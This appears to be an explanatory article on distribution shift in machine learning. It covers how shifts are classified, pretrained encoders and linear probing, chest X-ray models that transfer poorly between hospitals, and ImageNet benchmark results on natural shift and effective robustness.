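# Natural, subpopulation and synthetic distribution shift, and measuring a model's sensitivity when the shift is unknown

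## What is distribution shift, and what is unknown when a model is pretrained?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is used on. A classifier trained on chest X-rays from one hospital often does worse on X-rays from another, where the scanners, patients and diagnostic habits differ. The data available before deployment are called the source data, and the data the model receives after the shift are called the target data.

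The problem has become harder to specify since developers began to pretrain models, which means training one large model on a broad collection of data and releasing it for others to adapt to their own tasks. The data then changes at least twice between pretraining and the model's use on a patient, and the developer of the pretrained model usually knows nothing about either change.

### The joint distribution and three ways it can change

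Each example pairs an input x, such as an X-ray, with its correct label y, such as "pneumonia". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that the training examples and all later examples are drawn independently from the same P(x, y). If this holds, a developer can get a fair estimate of a model's later accuracy by testing it on a random part of the data held back from training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions, which violates this assumption. They point out that no model can handle every shift, because the test data might bear no resemblance to the training data. Any claim that a model is robust must therefore be limited to certain kinds of shift.

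The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given its label. These factorizations give three elementary kinds of shift.

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A hospital buys a new scanner and its images gain contrast, but each image still warrants the same diagnosis.
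- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, though each case looks as it would in summer.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes. Radiologists at two hospitals draw the line for an enlarged heart in different places, so the same image gets different labels.

Covariate shift can make a model's predictions worse even though the right answer for each image stays the same. A fitted model approximates P(y|x) well only where it had source data, and the shift can put inputs outside that region. Pretrained representations often help, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), as long as the old and new images share low-level structure.

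Label shift changes the right answer, even though every disease looks the same as before. Suppose that a certain shadow appears in 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and in 10% of those without (both figures are invented). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia given the shadow is 0.8 × 0.342 / (0.8 × 0.342 + 0.1 × 0.658) at Mount Sinai, or about 81%. At the NIH it is about 9%. A model that called every such shadow pneumonia would usually be right at Mount Sinai, but at the NIH it would raise about ten false alarms for each correct diagnosis.

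So P(y|x) changes under label shift too, and the definitions overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore reserves the term "concept shift" for cases in which the class boundaries themselves change. It ranks these cases as the hardest, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

Few real shifts are purely of one type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics have found them insufficient for common tasks. It is hard to tell from the data which type of shift has occurred. If the target inputs look exactly like the source inputs, an analyst without target labels would estimate no loss of accuracy, yet the target labels could be anything. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance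 When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) uses this argument to show that nobody can identify a general joint shift without target labels. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), an analyst cannot even distinguish label shift from covariate shift from the data alone.

This matters because different shifts need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) gives the example of recalibrating a model's outputs, which often corrects for a change in disease frequency but assumes that nothing else has changed. A new scanner can alter the outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency, but recalibration would be the wrong fix for it.

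### Encoder, linear probe and fine-tuning

Developers often pretrain an encoder, a function g that turns an input x into a vector g(x), called the representation of x. Pretraining does not require labels. For example, one common method trains the encoder to give matching vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph.

Somebody else then reuses the encoder for their own task, called the downstream task. The simplest way is to put a linear head on top. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) write the whole model as f(x) = W g(x), where W is a matrix with one row for each class. Multiplying a row by the representation g(x) gives that class a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

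There are two main ways to fit this model. In linear probing, the user freezes g and trains only W on labelled downstream examples; the resulting classifier is a linear probe. This takes little compute because W is small. With seven possible findings and a representation of 1,024 numbers, W has 7,168 weights, while the encoder may have billions. In fine-tuning, the user also trains the encoder's weights. Some users do one and then the other. Frozen encoders are widely used. For example, in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran linear probes on 15 public vision models with up to 7 billion parameters.

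The choice between linear probing and fine-tuning affects how useful a test of the released encoder is. Linear probing leaves g unchanged, so the hospital runs the same encoder that was tested before release. Fine-tuning replaces g with a different function, which the earlier measurements may not describe. For example, Nern and colleagues found that their measure of an encoder's sensitivity tracked robustness under linear probing, but they found no such relation under fine-tuning.

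### Two gaps

Building and using a pretrained classifier involves pretraining data, downstream training data, and the deployment data that the finished classifier receives in use. Writers use "distribution shift" both for the difference between pretraining data and downstream data and for the difference between downstream training data and deployment data. This causes much confusion because these are different kinds of shift.

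The task stays the same across the second gap. Both sides have X-rays and the same list of diagnoses, so one can ask whether P(x), P(y) or P(y|x) has changed. That question only partly makes sense across the first gap. The pretraining data may have no labels, or labels such as "speedboat" that are irrelevant to medicine. The inputs may not overlap either, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual notion of a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined when the two sets of inputs don't match. A collection of street scenes and pets doesn't determine the probability of pneumonia given an X-ray, so there is no pretraining P(y|x) to compare with the hospital's.

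Most benchmarks test the second gap. With the data sets that Yu and colleagues survey, researchers usually train a model for a task in some environments and test it on the same task in others, for instance with new backgrounds, camera locations or hospitals. Some benchmarks, such as the variants of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), have no training data of their own. They still fit this pattern because researchers use them to test models that can already recognise the ImageNet classes.

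Work on encoder sensitivity mainly concerns the first gap. Nern and colleagues compare how an encoder behaves on its pretraining images and on the images of a downstream task. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, evaluate encoders without any downstream task.

Odonnat and colleagues studied both gaps in separate experiments. In the first, they trained and tested probes within each of 18 data sets and took the average error as a sign of how hard the transfer from pretraining was. This experiment has no second gap, apart from whatever shifts some of the data sets contain by design. In the other experiment, they deliberately added a second gap by training a probe on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and testing it on corrupted images of the same kind.

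### One encoder, two hospitals

An encoder might be pretrained on web photographs, probed on X-rays from one hospital and then used in another. DINOv3, an encoder from Meta, was pretrained on web photographs. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) adapted it to seven sets of chest X-rays in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*. None of the encoders they used had been pretrained on medical images. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%.

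On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the frozen 7-billion-parameter encoder with a light classifier reached 78.9%, while the best fine-tuned model reached 82.7% with less than a fiftieth of the parameters. The frozen encoder trailed by similar margins on the other datasets, mostly 3 to 5 points at the same image resolution. This comparison measures the first gap only indirectly, because the fine-tuned model had also been pretrained on photographs. Still, it shows that training on X-rays supplied something the frozen representation lacked, and that the encoder's larger size did not make up for it.

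For the second gap, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on the Boston images and tested on images from Stanford and the NIH. AUROC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 points, but these runs used full fine-tuning, so we can't infer from them how well a linear probe would transfer. AUROC fell further in an older study by Zech and colleagues, who fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai. It dropped from 80.2% at Mount Sinai to 71.7% on NIH images and 75.6% on images from Indiana. The Indiana drop was not statistically significant, but the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

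A model's measured loss at a new hospital depends on the score used as well as on the hospital. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases, whereas a clinic has to pick a threshold and act on it. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven architectures on each of four public X-ray sets and tested each on the other three. They set the thresholds on the source hospital's data, as a real user would have to. The pronounced losses were in the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the same trade-off across all thresholds. Label shift can cause part of such a loss, since both scores tend to fall when a disease is rarer, but extra false alarms are a problem for a hospital even if AUROC is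 stable.

All three elementary changes occur between these hospitals. The inputs differ, with the front-to-back view used in 58% of the Boston images, 85% of Stanford's and 40% of the NIH's. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source hospital could do so for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Disease rates differ as well, so a network can predict disease partly by recognizing the hospital. On pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 86.1% for pneumonia. A network trained on the pooled images scored 93.1% on new images from the same two places and 81.5% in Indiana, where recognizing the hospital did not help.

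The third change is in the labels. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, think it is the main one. When other groups relabelled NIH images, agreement with the original labels for pneumonia was as low as 10% by F1 score. Cohen and colleagues also found that models transferred well for some findings, such as an enlarged heart, and erratically for others, which they would not expect if only the images had changed. The relabelling evidence is strong, but the argument from uneven transfer is weaker, because a new scanner could easily blur small nodules and leave the outline of the heart intact. Concept shift between hospitals is real, but how much of the drop in performance it causes is uncertain.

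### What the developer does not know at release

The encoder's developer publishes the weights without knowing the task. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that people often build applications on public encoders, and the classifier on top may be private, so the developer may never learn that it exists. The developer also does not decide whether users will probe the encoder or fine-tune it.

The inputs are also unknown, and they determine the size of the first gap. In linear-probe tests reported in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), DINOv3 was competitive on chest X-rays. On microscope slides of tissue, it only matched ResNet50, an older generic network, and fell well short of specialised models. Its developer could not have predicted this difference from the encoder's score on photographs.

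When a model is pretrained, there are no labels to test it against because the classes do not exist yet. Labels may stay scarce even after deployment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that clinical images arrive without verified diagnoses, which makes a deployed model's performance difficult or impossible to assess.

Last, the developer does not know the kind of shift, either in the terms used above or in the categories benchmark builders prefer: natural, subpopulation and synthetic. Even someone who has both data sets may not know it. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares X-rays from Stanford with those from the NIH and attributes the shift to equipment and population, but lists any differences in behaviour between the two sites as unknown.

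The developer still has the encoder and a supply of unlabelled images. Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by the target data they need. With labelled target data, one can test a model. With unlabelled target data, one can try to predict its accuracy. Without any target data, one can only study properties of the model or its training data. Sensitivity measures, which record how much a representation or output changes when the input changes slightly, can be used even without target data.

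## How are shifts sorted into natural, subpopulation and synthetic?

People who build robustness benchmarks usually start from a data set rather than from the factors of P(x, y), and describe its shift as natural, subpopulation or synthetic. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gave an early version of this list, dividing existing benchmarks into those that corrupt the data, those that switch to another data source, and those that change how well each subgroup is represented. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) used a similar list of corruptions, reproduced data sets and novel subpopulations, and added shifts "in the wild" as a fourth group, although most of these are natural by the usual definition. The list is a convention, and its terms vary in meaning between papers.

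### Natural and synthetic shift

The usual definitions of "natural" and "synthetic" come from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift natural if the data sets contain only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness.

Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. Their synthetic shifts include 38 corruptions (such as noise, blur and simulated fog), images restyled by an algorithm, and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a classifier fail.

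Taori and colleagues distinguished natural from synthetic shifts because most robustness research had used synthetic ones, which are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. Natural shifts, such as the difference between two collections of photographs, can't be written as a formula, so it was unclear whether results on synthetic shifts would carry over to them.

A shift counts as natural if nobody altered the images, even if it is unlikely to occur in practice. Taori and colleagues count ImageNet-A as natural, although its builders kept only web photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified, a selection that no hospital or website would produce by accident. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten data sets drawn from real applications, similarly criticizes ObjectNet, whose photographs come from a few prescribed viewpoints. It also gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained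 only on daytime photographs and tested only at night. The photographs could all be genuine, but a sensible developer would not train the detector that way.

A shift that involves artificial data can still be realistic. If real street scenes are expensive to label, a developer might well train a model on simulated streets and deploy it on real ones.

### Two meanings of subpopulation shift

*WILDS* treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups. If P_d is the distribution of examples within domain d, then the source distribution is Σ α_d P_d and the target distribution is Σ β_d P_d, where the weights α and β each sum to 1. In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the target data also occurs in the source data, but the weights can differ. The aim is to do well on every domain, so the usual score is the model's accuracy on its worst domain.

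This score is justified because a fixed model's accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the groups. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a group that makes up 90% of the source data, and 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If the groups become equally common, this falls to 77.5%, and it can't fall below 60% under any weighting. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to replace a search over all possible mixtures with a maximum over the groups.

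A subpopulation benchmark doesn't need test data with different group proportions from the training data. In CivilComments, a WILDS task about detecting toxic online comments, the validation data have the same distribution as the training data. The shift is hypothetical, and the worst-group score shows how the model would do if it received only comments from the worst group.

Santurkar and colleagues also use "subpopulation shift" for a harder case, where the target data contain subgroups that are absent from the source data. To build BREEDS, they grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones by visual similarity, so that all dog breeds became "dog". They then randomly assigned each breed to the source or the target, so a model might learn what a dog is from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians.

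*WILDS* would classify this as "domain generalization", where the source and target domains don't overlap, rather than as subpopulation shift. If every group occurs in the source data, a developer with group labels can measure the worst-group accuracy before deployment. Here the source data contain no Dalmatians, so the developer can't use them to estimate accuracy on Dalmatians.

Later papers have both widened and narrowed the term. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, include four types:

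- Spurious correlation: an irrelevant attribute predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are rare in the source data.
- Class imbalance: some labels are rare in the source data.
- Attribute generalization: some values of an attribute don't occur in the source data.

This covers the meanings in both BREEDS and WILDS, as well as much of label shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), however, uses "subpopulation shift" only for groups defined by a spurious feature.

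### Why the categories overlap

"Natural" and "synthetic" describe how a shift was produced, while "subpopulation" describes what changed. A subpopulation shift can therefore be either natural or synthetic.

Waterbirds is the standard example. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background in the training data, while in the test data each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The proportions of the four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, therefore change between training and test. *AIM* (2025) calls Waterbirds a synthetic data set designed to test shifts in group distributions.

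Even so, the source and target images in Waterbirds are both composites, so the shift comes from the proportions, which pasting lets the experimenter control. In ImageNet-C, the shift is the alteration itself, because corruptions are added to clean ImageNet photographs.

The table uses Taori and colleagues' test to distinguish natural from synthetic shift, and it applies both meanings of subpopulation shift. "No named groups" means the benchmark's builders didn't define any groups, though the mix of subgroups may still differ between the two sides of the shift.

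| Data set | Source → target | How the shift was produced | Subpopulation shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | ImageNet photographs → a new collection made by the same procedure | Natural | No named groups |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet photographs → web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Natural, but filtered by a model | No named groups |
| ImageNet-C | Clean photographs → the same kind of photographs with noise, blur or simulated weather | Synthetic | No named groups |
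| Camelyon17 | Lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals → tissue from another hospital | Natural | Only in the BREEDS sense (unseen groups) |
| CivilComments | Online comments → comments on other articles, scored by the demographic groups they mention | Natural | Yes, known groups |
| FMoW | Satellite images from before 2013 → images from 2016 or later, scored on the worst region | Natural | Yes for regions; for years, only in the BREEDS sense |
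| Living-17 (from BREEDS) | Some subclasses of 17 kinds of living thing → other subclasses | Unmodified images, split by design | Yes, unseen groups |
| Waterbirds | Birds mostly on matching backgrounds → birds evenly split between backgrounds | Synthetic | Yes, known groups |

Living-17 is hard to classify. It is natural by Taori and colleagues' test because nobody modified the images, but Santurkar and colleagues write that their method, BREEDS, lets them "synthesize" shifts. *WILDS* puts BREEDS in a separate category for benchmarks that split real data in a constrained way.

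Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, avoid this problem by classifying each experiment several times. They reviewed 449 papers on language models and recorded what changes in P(x, y) separately from how the change arose. Their categories for the latter depend on how much the experimenter controls:

- In a naturally occurring shift, the experimenter controls neither the data nor the way it is divided.
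- In a split of a natural corpus, the experimenter controls only the division, for example by putting all the long sentences in the test set.
- In a generated shift, one side is natural and the experimenter designs the other.
- In a fully generated data set, the experimenter designs both.

This scheme is for text, but it extends easily to images. Under it, Living-17 is a split of a natural corpus and Waterbirds is fully generated. Neither classification affects what one can say about subgroups.

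### Sorting by the part of P(x, y) that changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that it is most useful to ask whether P(x) or P(y|x) has changed, because the answer affects what a developer should do. If only P(x) changes, one model can in principle serve both populations. If P(y|x) changes, a model may have to do worse on the source to do well on the target. The developer may then need new labels from the target, or a variable that the original data left out.

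They studied shifts between places and between years in five tabular data sets about people, taxi rides and traffic accidents, and tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. To find out why accuracy fell, they compared source and target on the inputs that both have in common. They weighted each input x in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the source and target densities of the inputs. This weight is small wherever either density is small. It gives the inputs the same distribution on both sides, so any remaining difference in accuracy must come from a change in P(y|x).

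Changes in P(y|x) were the main cause of accuracy loss in most cases. An income classifier lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy when moved from California to Puerto Rico, and the method attributed 89% of this loss to P(y|x). A model of taxi rides lost 16.1 points between New York and Bogotá, all of it from P(y|x). For 169 source–target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues give the share in which P(y|x) was mainly responsible as 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another. Shifts over time looked different. Between 2010 and 2017, a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points, with only 13% of the loss from P(y|x).

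They attribute this to tables leaving out relevant variables. Two people with the same education and occupation can have different chances of earning over $50,000 in California and in Puerto Rico, because the table doesn't describe the local economy. But a photograph usually contains whatever the annotator used to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, draws the same contrast between tables and images.

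The result for tabular data is convincing, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the claim about images. They also make an exception for severe labelling noise, which may well apply to chest X-rays because their pneumonia labels are disputed.

The study also shows that knowing that a shift is natural reveals little about it. The moves from California to Puerto Rico and from 2010 to 2017 were both natural, but they changed different parts of the distribution. Liu and colleagues then constructed a shift in age by drawing 80% of the source data, but only 20% of the target data, from people aged 25 or under. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of the loss to P(y|x). They call this shift synthetic, though they altered no records, and it is a subpopulation shift by the WILDS definition.

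Across methods and configurations, source accuracy also predicted target accuracy much better for the age shift (R² = 0.84) than for the move to Puerto Rico (R² = 0.19). A developer who chose the best model in California could have had little confidence that it was also the best in Puerto Rico.

Knowing that P(y|x) changed is not enough to identify the cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the change could come from a new causal mechanism, a shift in some unmeasured variable, or the way patients entered the data. These causes can look the same statistically but need different solutions.

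### Sorting by attribute and label

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe every image by a list of attributes. One of them is the label, and the others are nuisances that the classifier should ignore. For a mammogram, the label might be "cancer" and a nuisance might be the hospital. If a stands for the full list of attributes, the distribution factors as

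P(x, a) = P(a) P(x|a).

Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes P(a) but leaves P(x|a) alone, so that the same attributes always produce the same kind of image. They define three types of shift, which are easiest to see in a toy task of recognising shapes that come in different colours:

- Spurious correlation: two attributes are correlated in the source but independent in the target. Most hearts in the source are red, so a model can learn to call red things hearts.
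- Low-data drift: a value is much rarer in the source than in the target. The source contains only a handful of red shapes.
- Unseen data shift: a value has zero probability in the source but not in the target. The source contains no red shapes at all. Wiles and colleagues also require at least two other colours in the source, so that the model has a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter.

This scheme separates kinds of shift that the term "subpopulation shift" groups together. Changes in the proportions of known groups are mostly low-data drift, BREEDS is unseen data shift, and the main difficulty in Waterbirds is a spurious correlation. The scheme is useful for experiments because a researcher can vary the strength of each shift while using the same pool of images. Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods this way.

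Wiles and colleagues state that their three types together can describe any shift in a label and one nuisance attribute. This is reasonable, because the joint probability of the two is P(label | nuisance) × P(nuisance), and the types cover changes in both factors. But it depends on the assumption that P(x|a), the distribution of inputs given the attributes, stays the same. If a hospital buys a new scanner and "scanner" is on the list of attributes, this is an unseen data shift. If nobody thought to include it, the same attributes now produce different images, and the framework doesn't apply. The three types also exclude changes in how people assign labels, and Wiles and colleagues treat label noise as a separate condition.

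Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, try to measure the shift without a list of attributes. They train a network to tell source examples from target examples and then examine the features z that it has learned. Let p and q be the source and target distributions. Some feature values occur on only one side; call this set S. Others occur on both sides; call this set T. They define

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

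correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that are new or have disappeared. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between shared features and the label has changed, and the square root in its formula gives less weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both lie between 0 and 1. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) makes a similar division between shifts within the range of the source data and shifts outside it.

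Most of the data sets that Ye and colleagues measured had mainly one kind of shift. Camelyon17 had mainly diversity shift, while a modified version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, had mainly correlation shift. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which people can hardly tell apart. They assume that both data sets have the same label frequencies, after reweighting if necessary, and follow the same labelling rule, so their measurements can't detect a change in that rule. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the division between diversity and correlation shift, and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

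### Does the threefold division cover every shift?

The definitions above don't cover every shift. Images that a simulator renders from scratch are neither unmodified photographs nor modifications of existing ones. If a hospital's archive starts to compress its X-rays, existing images are modified, but not "specifically to test robustness", so that shift is also neither natural nor synthetic by Taori and colleagues' wording.

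A change of task is also hard to classify. Web photographs and X-rays differ in how they were collected, which resembles a natural shift, but they also have different classes. Taori and colleagues required compatible classes on both sides of the shift. They also focused on test sets with carefully reviewed labels, so that an ideal classifier would do about equally well on both sides. These choices make the test fair but exclude most concept shift.

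The threefold division also doesn't account for when a shift happens, which is a problem when the data depend on the model's own actions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents that learn by acting in an environment, records both when a change happens and which part of the interaction changes.

Calling every non-synthetic shift natural would close these gaps, but "natural" would then mean very little.

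"Subpopulation" has the opposite problem, because it can apply to any shift. If each distinct pair of input and label counts as its own group, then any two data sets are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions, apart from groups that occur in only one of them. Every shift is then a subpopulation shift in the broad sense of Yang and colleagues, so the term is informative only once the groups are defined.

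Other writers don't use these three categories. For instance, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, sorts shifts into covariate, label and concept shift. But the alternatives require more information about the target. Liu and colleagues needed labelled target data, as did Ye and colleagues. Wiles and colleagues needed to know which attributes would vary. A developer about to release an encoder usually has neither kind of information.

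## What have benchmarks of natural shift found?

Most research on natural shift uses ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers compare a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set with its accuracy on images collected in another way. Classifiers trained on ImageNet alone lose a lot of accuracy, and few of the methods invented to prevent this have worked. Models pretrained on web images lose much less, partly because their training data already include some of the kinds of image that were meant to be new to them.

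### What differs from ImageNet

The table lists the main test sets. Most of the counts come from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) and Taori and colleagues.

| Test set | Size | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | A new collection made by the same procedure |
| ObjectNet | About 50,000 images, 313 classes (113 shared with ImageNet) | Objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds |
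| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Renditions, such as paintings, toys and embroidery |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 images, 30 broad classes | Video frames |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 images, 24 broad classes | Video frames |

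ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch count as natural because nobody altered the images. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) groups them with ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A under natural shift, although it calls the move to sketches a strong change of style. The group includes both new photographs and drawings, which models cope with for different reasons.

The video sets also allow a stricter test. Researchers score a classifier on one "anchor" frame from each clip, and then on whichever of the 20 or so surrounding frames it does worst on. These frames look nearly the same to a person.

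The WILDS tasks come with their own training data. They include Camelyon17, where the test data come from new hospitals, and FMoW, where they come from later years. In iWildCam, another WILDS task, a model names the animal in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera, and the test photographs come from cameras that are not in the training data. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, count 182 species and 129,809 training images in iWildCam.

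### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

ImageNetV2 has the smallest shift of these test sets because its builders tried to avoid one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected photographs from Flickr, as the ImageNet team had, and kept to a similar upload period. They paid crowdworkers to check the labels using the original instructions. Models spanning a decade of research lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

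To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A_S and A_S′ be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and let A_D and A_D′ be its accuracy over the full distributions behind them. Then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′).

Sampling error in the new test set, A_D′ − A_S′, is only about 1 point with 10,000 images. Each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test set, A_S − A_D, which many had suspected because researchers had tuned their models on the same images for years. If overfitting had caused the drop in accuracy, newer models should have gained little on the new images.

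That leaves A_D − A_D′, a real difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues recovered the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. So a slight, unintended difference in how people filtered photographs lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

### Effective robustness

Since better ImageNet models also do better on ImageNetV2, a high score under shift may only reflect a generally good model. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

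ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is a baseline fitted to ordinary models.

A straight line through the raw accuracies is a poor baseline at the extremes. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet, acc₂ = 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2%, gives a negative accuracy to any model that scores 18% or less. Researchers usually fit the line on the logit scale instead, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. (The probit scale, another common choice, stretches both ends in a similar way.) As Singh and colleagues write it,

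β(x) = σ(w · logit(x) + b),

where σ turns a logit back into an accuracy, and w and b come from a linear regression over the baseline models.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the regression gives w = 1 and b = −0.69, which means that the shift halves a baseline model's odds of being right. A baseline model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. One with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Now take two new models:

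- Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under shift, so ρ = 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points.
- Model B scores 90% and 80%, so ρ = 80 − 81.8 = −1.8 points.

Model A has more effective robustness, but model B is right more often on the shifted images, so a developer choosing between them should deploy B. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy that a robustness method produces in a given model. If model A came from applying such a method to a baseline model with 88% standard accuracy and 78.6% shifted accuracy, then τ = 75 − 78.6 = −3.6 points. The method would have raised effective robustness but lowered shifted accuracy, and a useful method has to raise both.

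### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used some method to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Among the standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy under shift very well, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust.

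Hardly any robustness method lifted a model above the line on these photographs, even when it worked well on synthetic shifts. Extra training data sometimes did, but only a little. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which used 300 million images from a private Google collection, dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a drop of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection landed slightly below the line.

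More data of the same kind did not make models more robust than their standard accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and on as few as 125 of its classes. Models trained on the smaller sets were less accurate, but they stayed on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift. The researchers acknowledge that this experiment can't rule out a benefit from training sets larger than ImageNet.

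The exception on video frames was adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. It raised effective robustness by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But for ResNet-50, relative robustness was negative on both (−8.5 and −0.7 points), so an ordinarily trained network was still more accurate on these frames.

Some robustness methods did help with renditions, such as drawings and sculptures. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, and a combination of two data-augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11.2. The often-repeated conclusion that robustness methods don't help with natural shift therefore holds much better for new photographs than for renditions. One plausible reason is that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture,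 which renditions simplify, so any training that makes texture less reliable should help.

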